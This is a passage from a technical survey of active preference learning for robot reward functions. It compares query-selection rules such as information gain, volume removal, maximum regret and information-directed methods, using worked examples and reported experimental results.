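The rules differ most at the first question, when all comparisons tie under volume removal. The first term of information gain is also 1 bit for all of them, but the second term differs between them and is smallest for the longest ψ, because a longer ψ produces larger reward differences and more predictable choices. Under information gain, the first question is therefore the pair in the pool whose features differ most.

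For the household robot from the last section, which has to learn how fast to move, asking about 4.9 and 5.1 m/s would provide 0.002 bits of information, and asking about 2 and 8 m/s would provide 0.61 bits. The best question compares the two extremes, 0 and 10 m/s, and would provide 0.76 bits.

This advantage shrinks as the robot learns. Once it has narrowed the ideal speed to between 2.5 and 3.75 m/s, comparing 0 with 6.25 m/s splits that range evenly but yields only 0.035 bits. Comparing 0 with about 7.25 m/s yields slightly more, about 0.04 bits, because the speeds are further apart, even though the split is less even.

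### Computing the score

In practice the robot replaces the averages with a sample of M weight vectors. The score of a comparison becomes

(1/M) × Σ over answers Σ over sampled w of P(answer | w) × log₂( M × P(answer | w) / S )

where S is the sum of P(answer | w′) over all the sampled vectors w′. The fraction inside the logarithm compares how strongly one vector predicts the answer with how strongly the sample predicts it on average. In the clear even split, a vector that gives answer A a probability of 0.95 has a fraction of 1.9, because the average is 0.5. A vector that gives A a probability of 0.05 has a fraction of 0.1. If every vector predicts the answer equally strongly, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the score is 0.

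Bıyık and colleagues point out that information gain requires computation of the same order as volume removal, since both scores need the same choice probabilities. With 100 sampled weight vectors and a pool of 500,000 comparisons, the robot computes 50 million probabilities before each question.

### The guarantee for greedy choice

In 2019 Bıyık and colleagues stated the same guarantee for information gain that Sadigh had proved for volume removal. The proof relies on a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher about choosing a set of items with diminishing returns. Information has diminishing returns if the list of questions is fixed in advance. A second question then adds no more information after the first, averaged over the possible first answers, than it would alone.

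The robot, however, picks each question after hearing the earlier answers. For that it needs the stronger property that Golovin and Krause called adaptive submodularity, under which the expected benefit of a question may not rise after any particular answer. Information gain lacks this property, as a small example shows. Suppose answers are free of error and the weights point at 10°, 40° or 70°, with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. Two comparisons are available:

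- Comparison X separates 70° from the other two directions and is worth 0.29 bits.
- Comparison Y separates 10° from the other two and is worth 0.47 bits.

One time in ten, the answer to Y rules out 10°. The other two directions are then equally likely, so X gives a full bit of information, more than three times its original value. The other nine times, the answer to Y leaves only 10°, and X gives no information. The average value of X after Y is therefore 0.1 bits, which is why the result for fixed lists still holds. Volume removal avoids this rise in X's value because it counts unnormalised probability. X would remove 0.095 of the original volume if asked at the start, and 0.05 if asked after Y has ruled out 10°.

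The journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, withdraws the guarantee for this reason, so neither rule has a useful guarantee.

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, explain that when answers are free of error, greedy information gain makes the same choices as generalized binary search. The average number of questions greedy information gain then needs to identify one hypothesis is at most ln(1/p) + 1 times the minimum, where p is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 1,000 equally likely weight vectors, this factor is 7.9. If tests are noisy, a learner may remain uncertain about which hypothesis is correct even after running all of them, as *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out.

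Golovin and colleagues also show that greedily choosing tests by information gain can work very badly when one hidden factor affects many answers. In one version of their example, the learner has to find which of 1,024 classes is correct, and each class comes in two variants. One test reveals the variant but nothing about the class. Ten others each reveal one binary digit of the class number, but one variant reverses every digit. Until the learner knows the variant, each digit test is equally likely to give either result, whatever the class. Each of the eleven tests therefore has zero information gain on its own, although together they identify the class. The greedy learner instead checks the classes one at a time, which takes about 512 tests on average.

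The usual choice model rules out this trap because it assumes that mistakes are independent once the weights are known. Under that assumption, two comparisons that each give no information about the weights also give none together. The trap would return if, for example, there were an even chance that the person had confused the two answer buttons throughout the session. Each answer on its own would then be equally likely to be either option, whatever the weights. A check question with an obvious answer would expose the confusion, but a robot that scores questions only by their information about the weights would give it a score of zero.

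The same 2010 paper contains an early test of information gain on noisy comparisons. It used simulated people who chose between two lotteries, with payoffs of −10, 0 or 10 dollars and logistic noise, and the learner tried to identify which of four economic theories described their choices. Over 1,000 simulated runs, information gain did significantly better than random choice, while uncertainty sampling and generalized binary search did significantly worse. With two possible answers, uncertainty sampling ranks questions in the same order as volume removal with logistic probabilities, so this result was similar to the 2019 findings but came nine years earlier. A rule that Golovin and colleagues designed for noisy tests did better than information gain when the theories had fixed parameters, but marginally worse when the parameters were also uncertain.

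### When to stop asking

Information gain has units, so the robot can weigh it against the effort of answering. Bıyık and colleagues assign each comparison a penalty, which might reflect answering time or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The robot picks the comparison with the largest gain minus penalty and stops when this difference is negative for every comparison.

They present this as the optimal time to stop. The proof shows that the total gain from any longer series of questions cannot exceed its total cost. But it assumes that the later questions are fixed in advance, which is the same gap as in the greedy guarantee. In the example with three directions, if each question costs half a bit, the robot stops because comparison Y would gain only 0.47 bits and X less. It could instead ask Y, and then X only if the answer ruled out 10°. This plan always identifies the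 direction, which gains 0.57 bits, and it takes 1.1 questions on average, which cost 0.55 bits. The rule can therefore stop slightly too early, although it never asks a question that isn't worth its immediate cost.

For their main test, they used a cost that favours comparisons differing mainly in one feature:

cost = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

Both differences are absolute values, and ε is a constant. For the coffee-carrying arm, ψ = (8, −4) would have a cost of ε − 4, and ψ = (−10, 10) would have a cost of ε. The rationale is that people may find a comparison easier to interpret when one thing changes. But the cost is in feature units and is subtracted from information in bits, so its influence depends on how the designer scales the features. Because one answer gives at most one bit, a cost reduction of 4 would outweigh any difference in information.

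A comparison that varies only one feature also gives no information about trade-offs. If only the distance from the laptop differs, the cut is w₁ = 0, so the answer shows whether the person likes more distance but not how much uprightness they would give up for it.

Bıyık and colleagues tuned ε on 100 simulated users. For each user, they found when alignment first stayed within a band of 0.02 for three questions in a row, and recorded the ε that would have stopped the robot there. They then used the average ε with 100 new users. In all four environments, the robot stopped close to the point where its total gain minus cost was highest. A constant cost per question worked similarly well. A designer would also have to do this tuning in simulation, because the robot can't measure its alignment with a real person's weights.

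### The 2019 tests against volume removal

The simulations reused four tasks from the batch experiments: the linear system, driving, tossing, and reaching with a Fetch robot arm. For each task, Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 sets of true weights from the unit sphere, scaled every feature to unit variance under random actions, and let the robot choose from a pool of 500,000 random comparisons. Information gain raised alignment faster than volume removal on every task, with and without the "About Equal" answer. It also won on the three tasks where they repeated the test without a pool, searching over trajectories directly. (They left out the Fetch arm because the search would have taken too long.)

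The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers under information gain than under volume removal, and the difference was largest in the early questions, as the reasoning about the first question would predict. Random choice led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain, so most of the difference came from how hard the volume-removal questions were. Information gain learns faster than random choice mainly because its questions distinguish better between possible weights, since people answer them only slightly more reliably.

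Two user studies followed, one with 15 people using the driving and tossing simulations and one with 12 people using a real Fetch arm. Participants first ranked plain-language descriptions of the features, to encourage them to answer consistently. They then answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had chosen each question. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was from 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

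| Measure | Driving | Tossing | Fetch arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated easier to answer | Information gain (p < 0.005) | Information gain (p < 0.005) | Information gain (p < 0.005) |
| Fewer indistinguishable pairs | Information gain (p < 0.05) | Information gain (p < 0.005) | No significant difference reported |
| Preferred final behaviour | Information gain (p < 0.05) | Information gain (p < 0.05) | Not tested |

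For the last row, participants watched the best trajectory for each of the two learned sets of weights and rated which matched their preferences better. This is the strongest of the three measures because it reflects what the robot learned rather than how the questions felt. The ease ratings fit the theory well, but each person gave many of them, so the p-value is too low if the test treated every rating as independent.

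The studies may overstate the advantage over the original 2017 algorithm because they did not test the simpler factor that gives near-identical pairs low scores.

### What depends on the choice model

Computing information gain requires a model of how unpredictable the person's choices are, so a wrong model affects both what the robot learns from an answer and which question it asks. Suppose the arm is considering the usual four weight vectors, (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6), (0, 0.9) and (0.9, 0), and can ask one of two questions. The information gain of each question depends on the rationality factor β.

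| ψ | Split of the vectors | Gain if β = 1 | Gain if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, −4) | Three to one | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| (−2, 2) | Two to two | 0.22 | 0.94 |

A robot that assumes β = 10 asks the second question. If the person's true β is 1, the robot gets about a third of the information the first question would have provided, and it also interprets the answer with too much confidence.

In general, as in the two columns, choosing by information gain amounts to halving when the assumed noise is near zero. When the assumed noise is heavy, the gain is roughly proportional to the variance of the reward difference w·ψ across the plausible weights. The robot therefore looks for a long ψ in a direction where the weights are still uncertain, and an even split matters less.

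The robot can learn β, or the threshold δ for "About Equal", along with the weights, and Bıyık and colleagues describe two ways to choose questions when it does. The exact method counts only information about the weights, but it needs a separate sample of weights for each sampled value of the noise parameter, which increases 100 samples to 10,000. The other method needs less computation because it counts information about the weights and the noise parameter together, but the robot may then ask questions to learn how careful the person is, even though its goal is to learn the weights.

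Learning β doesn't help if people's mistakes don't follow the logistic model. Under that model, a choice is easy whenever the rewards are far apart, so the first question about speed was 0 or 10 m/s. Someone whose ideal is 4 m/s has to choose between a robot that never moves and one that is dangerously fast. The model gives this person an 88% chance of picking 0 m/s, but a real person might find both unacceptable and choose almost at random. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as its model of the person, and suggest giving the second term extra weight when designers want even easier questions.

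MacKay raised a broader version of this concern in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), warning that all three of his criteria assume the true hypothesis is among those considered, which "may prove to be their main weakness". For a robot with linear rewards, the assumption is that the person's preferences fit the chosen features. If they don't, the robot can become confident about the wrong weights and stop asking the questions that would reveal the problem.

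*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* cites 2021 work by Habibian and colleagues suggesting that easy questions may also mislead people about what the robot already understands. Someone who has to choose between two extremes might reasonably conclude that the robot has learned nothing from their earlier answers.

### Rewards with thousands of weights

The score requires samples from the posterior. A Metropolis walk can provide them for a handful of features, but it becomes impractical when the reward is a neural network with thousands of weights. The networks that Zhou and Biyik train have two layers of 64 units, with more than 4,000 weights between those layers alone. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over that many weights would need a covariance matrix with over 16 million entries. Their method, PreferenceEKF, works in a much smaller space:

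1. Train the network on eight comparisons with known answers for 420 steps, saving the weights after each step.
2. Discard the first 20 saved versions and keep every second one of the rest, which leaves 200. Find the 200 main directions in which they vary.
3. Describe any network by 200 coordinates, which state how far to move in each direction from the end of the training run. Start with a Gaussian distribution over these coordinates.
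4. Draw 100 sets of coordinates, convert each into a full network, and use their predictions to score a pool of 150,000 comparisons by information gain.
5. Ask the best question, update the Gaussian with an extended Kalman filter, and return to step 4.

The Kalman filter assumes that each observation is a linear function of the unknowns plus Gaussian noise. A choice between two trajectories doesn't fit this assumption, so the filter approximates the logistic curve by its tangent at the current estimate and treats the answer as a 1 or a 0 with noise of fixed variance. For a linear reward, it could update the estimate of w directly. Suppose the arm's estimate is (0, 0) with variance 0.07 in every direction, the noise variance is also 0.07, and the person prefers A when ψ = (−2, 2). The estimate moves to (−0.17, 0.17). The variance along ψ falls by a third, to 0.047, and the variance perpendicular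 to ψ stays the same.

With fixed noise, the filter moves the estimate in proportion to the slope of the logistic curve, which is steep where the answer is uncertain and nearly flat where it is predictable. A surprising answer to an apparently obvious question therefore barely changes the estimate, whereas the exact logistic update would change it a lot. This protects the robot against careless answers but makes it slow to correct a confident error. Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings. When the assumed noise was too low, the robot improved for a few questions and then got steadily worse.

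They compared the filter with four other ways to represent uncertainty about a network:

- An ensemble trains five networks separately and treats them as the sample.
- Dropout trains one network and switches off random weights to create variants.
- The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around one trained network.
- The last-layer method trains the network normally and runs a Markov chain over its final layer only.

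Zhou and Biyik tested the methods on 12 simulated tasks, with 60 comparisons per run and 5% to 15% of the answers wrong. They scored each method by how well its learned reward predicted 3,000 other comparisons, averaged over the course of learning. The filter did significantly better than the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation, and about as well as the much slower last-layer chain (p = 0.064).

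Their results also show how much each method gained by choosing questions with information gain instead of at random.

| Method | Improvement over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer Markov chain | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Kalman filter in a subspace | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions hardly helped the filter, so its lead over the ensemble came from learning more from each answer. With only 60 questions, a network reward and a pool of similar motions, any selection rule may add little once the updates are good.

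Zhou and Biyik also tried two other selection rules. One picks the comparison on which the sampled networks disagree most. The other picks the comparison with the highest answer entropy, which is information gain without its second term, the subtraction of the person's own uncertainty. Information gain did best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy. Under the two weaker rules, neither the filter nor the last-layer chain did better than it did with random comparisons. Subtracting the person's uncertainty therefore still matters for neural networks, even where choosing comparisons helps little overall.

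MacKay's concern also applies to the subspace. Its 200 directions come from training on eight comparisons, and if no combination of them produces the person's true reward, no number of answers will reveal it. Random directions, which need no initial answers, did worse than the trained ones when the subspace was small but caught up as it grew.

The hardest test used answers that real people had given to the same kinds of comparison in an earlier crowdsourcing project. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with information gain than with random questions. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to mixing many people with different preferences, since each method fits a single reward. Information gain could still help when one person answers every question, as in the 2019 studies. However, those studies compared it only with volume removal, so they did not test whether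 it beats random questions with real people.

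## Choosing comparisons by regret and behaviour (2019 onwards)

Information gain counts everything an answer reveals about the weights, including details that would never change what the robot does. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020), Wilde, Kulić and Smith object that this can waste the person's effort. People judge a robot by its behaviour. Quite different weights can have the same best path, so once the robot has found that path, learning the weights more precisely does not help with the task.

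Much of this work uses costs instead of rewards, so the person prefers the path with the lower w·φ. Suppose a warehouse robot has three ways to reach a loading dock. The first feature is the trip time in minutes, and the second is the number of metres the robot travels through an area workers want it to avoid.

| Path | Features | Cost if w = (1, 5) | Cost if w = (1, 0.8) | Cost if w = (1, 0.1) |
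|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle path | (6, 3) | 21 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Shortcut | (5, 8) | 45 | 11.4 | 5.8 |

The best path depends only on the ratio w₂/w₁, the number of minutes the person would give up to avoid one metre. The detour is best if the ratio is above 1.33, the shortcut if it is below 0.2, and the middle path in between. The weights (1, 0.3) and (1, 1.2) therefore lead to the same behaviour, although their alignment is only 0.83. Alignment can also be high when the best paths differ, as with the weights (1, 1.3) and (1, 1.4), whose alignment is 0.999. Confusing these two would hardly matter, though, because at a ratio of 1.4 the weighted total of minutes and metres is 10 for the detour and 10.2 for the middle path.

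Wilde, Kulić and Smith found the same pattern in the driving simulation, where the car has a continuous range of controls. They compared 3,000 random sets of weights with one user's weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values.

### Rejecting regions instead of volume

Wilde, Kulić and Smith's first remedy, in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019), was to divide the weights into equivalence regions instead of measuring volume. Each region contains all the weights that share a best path. The warehouse example has three such regions.

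The method is designed for industrial sites. A user draws one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid on a map, and the robot learns how much extra travel time each rule is worth. The weight on time is always 1, which fixes the scale of the other weights and means that cuts need not pass through the origin.

The robot keeps a probability for each region. After an answer, it multiplies that probability by one of three numbers:

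- p, if all the weights in the region favour the path the person chose
- 1 − p, if they all favour the other path
- ½, if the cut passes through the region

Here p is the person's assumed accuracy, for example 0.9. The robot always asks the person to compare its current path with an alternative. It picks the alternative for which the answer is expected to remove the most unnormalised probability. This is volume removal applied to a list of regions, so a tiny region can matter as much as a huge one.

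In 180 simulated runs of 30 questions each, the method converged on the right region in 70% of runs, compared with 40% for a version of volume removal adapted to the same paths. The simulated people answered according to volume removal's choice model, so the test did not favour the new rule. Wilde and colleagues explain the difference by the sizes of the regions, which vary enormously. Volume removal often removed a lot of volume without changing the probability of any region much. When the simulated people answered wrongly 20% of the time, whatever the question, the success rates fell to 42% for the new method and 20% for volume removal. Misjudging the person's accuracy by 0.1 made little difference.

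Some cases were slow even without many mistakes. If most cuts pass through the region that contains the true weights, the answers say little about that region. A wrong answer about the best path can also lower its probability so much that the robot takes many questions to show it again. The method still converges eventually if p is above one half. (Listing all the regions is intractable, because there can be exponentially many, so the robot works with those it finds by sampling weights.)

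The score does little to avoid uninformative cuts. Suppose the warehouse robot is using the detour, p is 0.9 and the three regions are equally likely. Comparing the detour with the shortcut cuts through the middle path's region. The robot gives each answer a 50% chance, so it expects to remove 50% of the probability. Comparing the detour with the middle path divides the regions one against two without cutting through any, and would remove only 46%. The robot therefore asks the first question, although the second would provide more information about which path is best (0.48 bits against 0.35). Ordinary volume removal has the same flaw.

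The rule also treats all mistakes about the best path alike, so confusing two almost equally good paths counts as much as confusing the detour with the shortcut.

### The maximum-regret rule

The 2020 rule takes the price of a mistake into account. The regret of planning with weights w when the person's weights are w′ is a ratio:

r(w, w′) = (cost under w′ of the path that is best for w) / (lowest possible cost under w′)

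A regret of 1 means that the chosen path costs no more than the best one. If the robot takes the shortcut when the person's weights are (1, 5), the cost is 45 instead of 10, a regret of 4.5. If it takes the detour when the weights are (1, 0.1), the cost is 10 instead of 5.8, a regret of 1.7. The robot doesn't know which of these mistakes it would make, so the rule adds the two regrets to get the pair's symmetric regret, 6.2. The symmetric regret is 3.3 for the detour and the middle path, and 2.4 for the middle path and the shortcut.

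The robot therefore shows the two extremes, the detour and the shortcut. Their costs are equal when w₂/w₁ is 0.625, so the answer places the ratio above or below that value. Someone whose weights are (1, 0.8) prefers the detour, which has a cost of 10, to the shortcut, which has a cost of 11.4. If the robot next compares the detour with the middle path, the same person prefers the middle path, which puts the ratio between 0.625 and 1.33. The possible weight directions still span 21°, but the middle path is best for all of them, so the robot can stop asking if the answers are reliable.

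To allow for wrong answers, the rule multiplies the symmetric regret by the posterior probabilities of both sets of weights:

score = p(w) × p(w′) × (r(w, w′) + r(w′, w))

If the person prefers the detour to the shortcut, and their answers are assumed to be 85% accurate, the probability of (1, 0.1) falls from 33% to 8%. Comparing the detour with the shortcut now scores 0.23, because the shortcut is probably not what the person wants. Comparing the detour with the middle path scores 0.69, so the person is asked about that pair next.

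The complete algorithm has five steps:

1. Sample sets of weights and compute the best path for each.
2. Score every pair of sampled weights and find the highest.
3. Show the person the best path for each of those two sets of weights.
4. Update the probabilities with the answer, and return to step 2 until the questions run out.
5. Average the weights over the posterior and use the path that is best for the average.

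Sampling is necessary because finding the exact maximum is a non-convex problem. The last step makes sense because cost is linear in the weights, so the path with the lowest cost under the average weights also has the lowest expected cost.

An older method, minimax regret elicitation, recommends the option with the smallest worst-case regret and chooses questions to reduce that regret. Regan and Boutilier published a version for reward functions in 2009. For the three sets of weights in the example, this method would recommend the detour, whose worst ratio is 1.7, compared with 2.1 for the middle path and 4.5 for the shortcut. The 2020 rule uses regret only to choose questions.

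It also resembles a rule by Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer that Bıyık and colleagues include in their APReL library. That rule picks two sets of weights that are both likely but differ greatly, and shows the best trajectory for each. Bıyık and colleagues recommend maximum regret when the goal is to find the best trajectory rather than to learn the reward.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith expect their questions to be easy because the two paths differ greatly in cost. The difference is certain to be large only for a person whose weights match one of the two sets used to choose the pair. For someone with weights (1, 0.8), the detour and the shortcut are the hardest of the three pairs to compare, because their costs differ by only 1.4. Under the logistic model, this person answers correctly with probability 0.80, compared with 0.95 for the middle path and the shortcut.

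The rule also focuses on the worst case. It picks the single highest-scoring pair of sampled weights, regardless of how many other samples resemble either one. If the middle path were best under 98 of 100 equally likely samples and each extreme path were best under one, the robot could still begin by comparing the two extremes.

### The trouble with ratios

An advantage of using a ratio is that it stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by the same number. But it can be misleadingly large when the lowest cost is close to zero. A path that costs 0.11 when the best costs 0.01 has a regret of 11, more than the 4.5 for taking the shortcut instead of the detour, although the two costs differ by only 0.1. If costs can be negative, the ratio can even rank paths in the wrong order. When the best path costs −10, a path that costs −5 has a regret of 0.5, which is lower than the best path's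 own regret of 1.

Adding the same penalty to every path also changes the ratio. Adding 100 minutes to all three warehouse paths would reduce the symmetric regret of the detour and the shortcut from 6.2 to 2.4 without changing the person's answers.

Later work therefore subtracts rewards instead of dividing them. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) defines regret as the reward lost by following the wrong path. This difference is never negative, and a penalty common to both paths cancels out of it. However, it grows with the length of the weight vector, so the designer has to fix that length.

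### Three simulations

The 2020 paper compared maximum regret with information gain on three tasks, with 200 runs of 10 comparisons for each. It measured path error and weight error. Path error is the proportion by which the learned path falls short of the best one under the true weights. Weight error is alignment rescaled so that 0 means perfect alignment and 1 means opposite directions.

On the standard four-feature driving task (Driver), choosing comparisons by information gain gave more accurate weights than choosing them by maximum regret. Path errors were about equal overall. Maximum regret had lower path error between the second and eighth comparisons, and information gain had slightly lower path error in the last two.

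Extended Driver adds features such as acceleration and distance travelled. On this task, information gain started better but improved little after the sixth comparison, finishing with a median path error of about 0.05. Maximum regret overtook it at the fourth comparison, and its median error was close to zero by the eighth, although neither method learned the weights well.

In the third task, Mobile, a robot crosses a building with 18 marked areas, and there are 19 weights to learn, one for each area and one for time. Both rules estimated the weights equally poorly, but maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs after five comparisons, while information gain had an average path error of about 0.15 after eight. This is the clearest evidence for the objection, because maximum regret produced better paths without more accurate weights.

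The Mobile result is also simple to explain. There were only between 5 and 32 distinct best paths, depending on the start and the goal, and five error-free answers can distinguish 32 possibilities. Learning the nineteen weights themselves would take far more than five answers. Both rules chose from the same small set of paths in this task. In the driving tasks, information gain chose from 500,000 pairs of random trajectories, while maximum regret chose from pairs of best paths for 200 sampled weights. Wilde, Kulić and Smith report that giving information gain the best paths instead did not change the driving results. The methods also used different choice models to update the weights. The simulated people followed the logistic model, but the maximum-regret learner assumed a fixed accuracy of 0.85, which should have put it at a disadvantage.

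Questions chosen by maximum regret were at least as easy to answer as those chosen by information gain. In Driver, the simulated person answered correctly with an average probability of 0.94 under maximum regret and 0.84 under information gain. The figures were 0.96 and 0.92 in Extended Driver, and 0.99 for both rules in Mobile. In Driver, the probability dipped at the fourth, eighth and tenth questions. The paper suggests that the robot was then close to the solution and had only similar paths left to compare.

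No people took part in these tests, and the paper lists a user study as future work. A year later, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues ran two user studies to test a slider that lets people show how strongly they prefer one path. They tried maximum regret in simulation, but chose the participants' questions either at random or by information gain.

### Whether a good path predicts other good paths

One argument for learning accurate weights is that they should carry over to new situations, whereas a path may be good only in the situation where the robot learned it. This matters because a robot usually has to do more than the task it learned on.

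To test this, Wilde, Kulić and Smith generated 40 random users and 200 random estimates of each user's weights. They measured each estimate's weight error and path error in the original driving scene, then its path error in five new scenes where the other car started in a different position. Path error in the original scene predicted path error in the new scenes well, with a correlation of 0.92, while the correlation for weight error was only 0.28. In Extended Driver, the correlations were 0.80 for path error and 0.27 for weight error.

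When weight error was below 0.01 (an alignment above 0.98), the car found the best path in every scene. Ten comparisons rarely brought the error that low, and larger errors had unpredictable effects. The weight estimates in this test were random, but a selection rule may leave errors of a particular kind. For example, a robot that learns only what matters in one scene could have a low path error there but badly wrong weights for anything the scene didn't involve.

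In Mobile, neither error predicted how well the robot would do with a different start and goal. Each feature records the distance travelled through a particular area, so comparisons between routes in one half of a building give no information about areas in the other half.

Path error is therefore not a safe measure in general either. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed the measures researchers use for learned rewards and found that most fall into two classes. Their worst-case analysis and examples show that both classes can fail to indicate how well the robot will behave.

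Fluri et al. (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied a third kind of error, how badly a learned reward predicts rewards on test data. They proved that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic sets of data for which regret can still be high. This is mainly because a robot optimising the learned reward moves away from the situations in the data, so an error that was rare in testing may become common in use.

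### Information about differences between policies

Maximum regret limits comparisons to paths that are each best for some weights. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, removed that restriction by separating what the robot needs to learn from what it asks. They illustrate the idea with a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes are unknown. It has time for only four moves, and two routes might be best. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. Under a rule for learning the whole reward, it would ask about all four.

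At each step, their method does the following:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find the best policy for each.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question that provides the most information about that difference.

Lindner and colleagues considered asking directly which policy is best, but saw two problems. The robot would need a probability for every possible policy, and it would waste questions deciding between policies that are almost equally good. Using the difference in reward solves the second problem, because a small difference leaves little to be uncertain about.

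The calculation is simple if the posterior over the weights is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ. Let v be the difference between the two policies' features. The difference in their rewards is then w·v, which has variance vᵀΣv. Lindner and colleagues treat an answer as a measurement of w·ψ with noise of variance σ², so a question with feature difference ψ reduces the variance to

vᵀΣv − (vᵀΣψ)² / (ψᵀΣψ + σ²)

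The robot picks the ψ that makes this smallest. Suppose the coffee-carrying arm is deciding between two policies that hold the cup equally upright but keep different distances from the laptop, so that v = (2, 0). If both weights have variance 1 and so does the noise, the variance of the difference is 4. Asking about ψ = (2, 0) reduces it to 0.8. Asking about ψ = (0, 6) leaves it at 4, because the question concerns only uprightness. Ordinary information gain would choose the second question, which provides 2.6 bits about the weights compared with 1.2 for the first. (These values can exceed one bit because the model treats an answer as a number instead of a choice.)

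*Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lindner, 2023) isolates the effect in two toy problems. In one, the robot moves along a chain of 20 states, and its actions have no effect in the first ten, so learning their rewards can't improve its decisions. In the other, it chooses between two branches and then moves at random along the one it picks. One branch has the highest single reward but the lower average, so a robot that looks for the highest reward asks the wrong questions. With a limited number of questions, the new method found better policies than the rival rules.

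The benefit depended heavily on the task. In Driver, the method found a better policy with fewer questions than the other rules, but was only slightly ahead of information gain. Its lead was much larger in a task where a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The robot learned from ratings of short clips instead of comparisons. After 20 ratings, the method's regret was 2.4, compared with 13.3 for information gain and 11.8 for random questions. Information gain spread its questions along the whole corridor, while the new method began with clips near the starting position and moved on as the robot's policy improved.

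Lindner and colleagues also tested a version with neural networks on eight standard movement tasks, using 1,400 simulated comparisons per run. On average it learned faster than information gain and random choice, but it did worse than random choice on a few tasks. It took about four times as long to run as the other methods. On the corridor task it took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the others, because it has to keep finding new candidate policies.

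Lindner and colleagues included maximum regret in their Driver test, where it did worse than Wilde, Kulić and Smith had reported in 2020. This weakens the case for the rule but doesn't overturn the earlier result. Wilde and colleagues had not released their code, so Lindner and colleagues wrote their own version. They also replaced the ratio with a difference, as Wilde and colleagues suggested, because many rewards in their tests were negative. They could not determine which part of the set-up caused the discrepancy.

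They also warn that their method may be a poor choice if the reward has to work in other environments, because the method is designed to ignore whatever doesn't matter in the current environment.

### Choosing what counts as the same behaviour

Both of these approaches need a planner that can find the best behaviour for many different rewards, which may be slow or impossible. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide what it means for two rewards to be alike. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′), which is high when the two sets of weights lead to similar behaviour. The robot then picks the comparison after which two sets of weights drawn from the posterior should be most alike:

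score = Σ over answers of E[ P(answer | w) × P(answer | w′) × f(w, w′) ] / P(answer)

The average E is over pairs of weights drawn from the current posterior, so the robot doesn't have to sample again for every possible answer. Bayes' rule makes this possible. Conditioning both draws on an answer divides by P(answer) twice, and weighting the result by the answer's probability multiplies by P(answer) once, which leaves one P(answer) in the denominator.

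The warehouse example shows how this differs from maximum regret. Suppose the three sets of weights are equally likely, answers are always correct, and f is minus the symmetric regret. The last column below gives the expected average symmetric regret between two draws after the answer, minus its lowest possible value of 2.

| Comparison | Symmetric regret | Information gain (bits) | Expected regret remaining |
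|---|---|---|---|
| Detour and middle path | 3.3 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Detour and shortcut | 6.2 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Middle path and shortcut | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

Every comparison separates one set of weights from the other two, so information gain doesn't favour any comparison. Maximum regret selects the detour and the shortcut. The generalised rule selects the detour and the middle path, because at worst the answer leaves the robot unsure between the middle path and the shortcut, the pair whose confusion causes the least regret. Asking about the two most different paths is therefore not always the best way to reduce regret.

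Ellis and colleagues used three versions of f that don't need a planner. The first checks whether two rewards predict the same answers to a set of test comparisons. The second compares the probabilities the two rewards assign to a fixed set of trajectories, where higher-reward trajectories are more likely. The third uses EPIC, a distance between reward functions from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). A low EPIC distance from the true reward predicts low regret. Information gain is a special case of the generalised rule, in which f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of w and doesn't depend on behaviour.

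The test comparisons and trajectories can come from the place where the robot will work, even if the person answers questions somewhere else. This addresses the weakness that Lindner and colleagues saw in their own method. Ellis and colleagues built all three of their experiments around such a transfer, with simulated people who answered correctly about 95% of the time:

- In an artificial problem with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the new setting.
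- In a feeding task, the robot learned where to hold a spoon with one model of arm and then had to use another.
- In a writing task, it learned from comments on a forum about pets' health and had to judge comments on a philosophy forum.

The generalised rule did better than information gain in all three tests. In the artificial problem, each version of f did best on the measure it was designed to improve. In the writing task, the version based on predicted answers did best even on the other version's measure, possibly because the robot plans only one question ahead.

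Part of this advantage arises because the generalised rule had examples from the new setting and information gain did not. Ellis and colleagues scored the rewards by the same measures that their rule optimises, not by the regret of a robot acting on them. They also compared the rule only with information gain, not with maximum regret or Lindner and colleagues' method.

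## Which weights the chosen comparisons determine (2018 to 2026)

Some query-selection rules are designed to leave weights unlearned if they don't affect behaviour. Other rules often do this unintentionally, because an answer constrains w only in directions in which the two trajectories' features differ. The posterior can therefore be narrow in one direction and wide in another, and a single alignment score doesn't show which directions remain uncertain.

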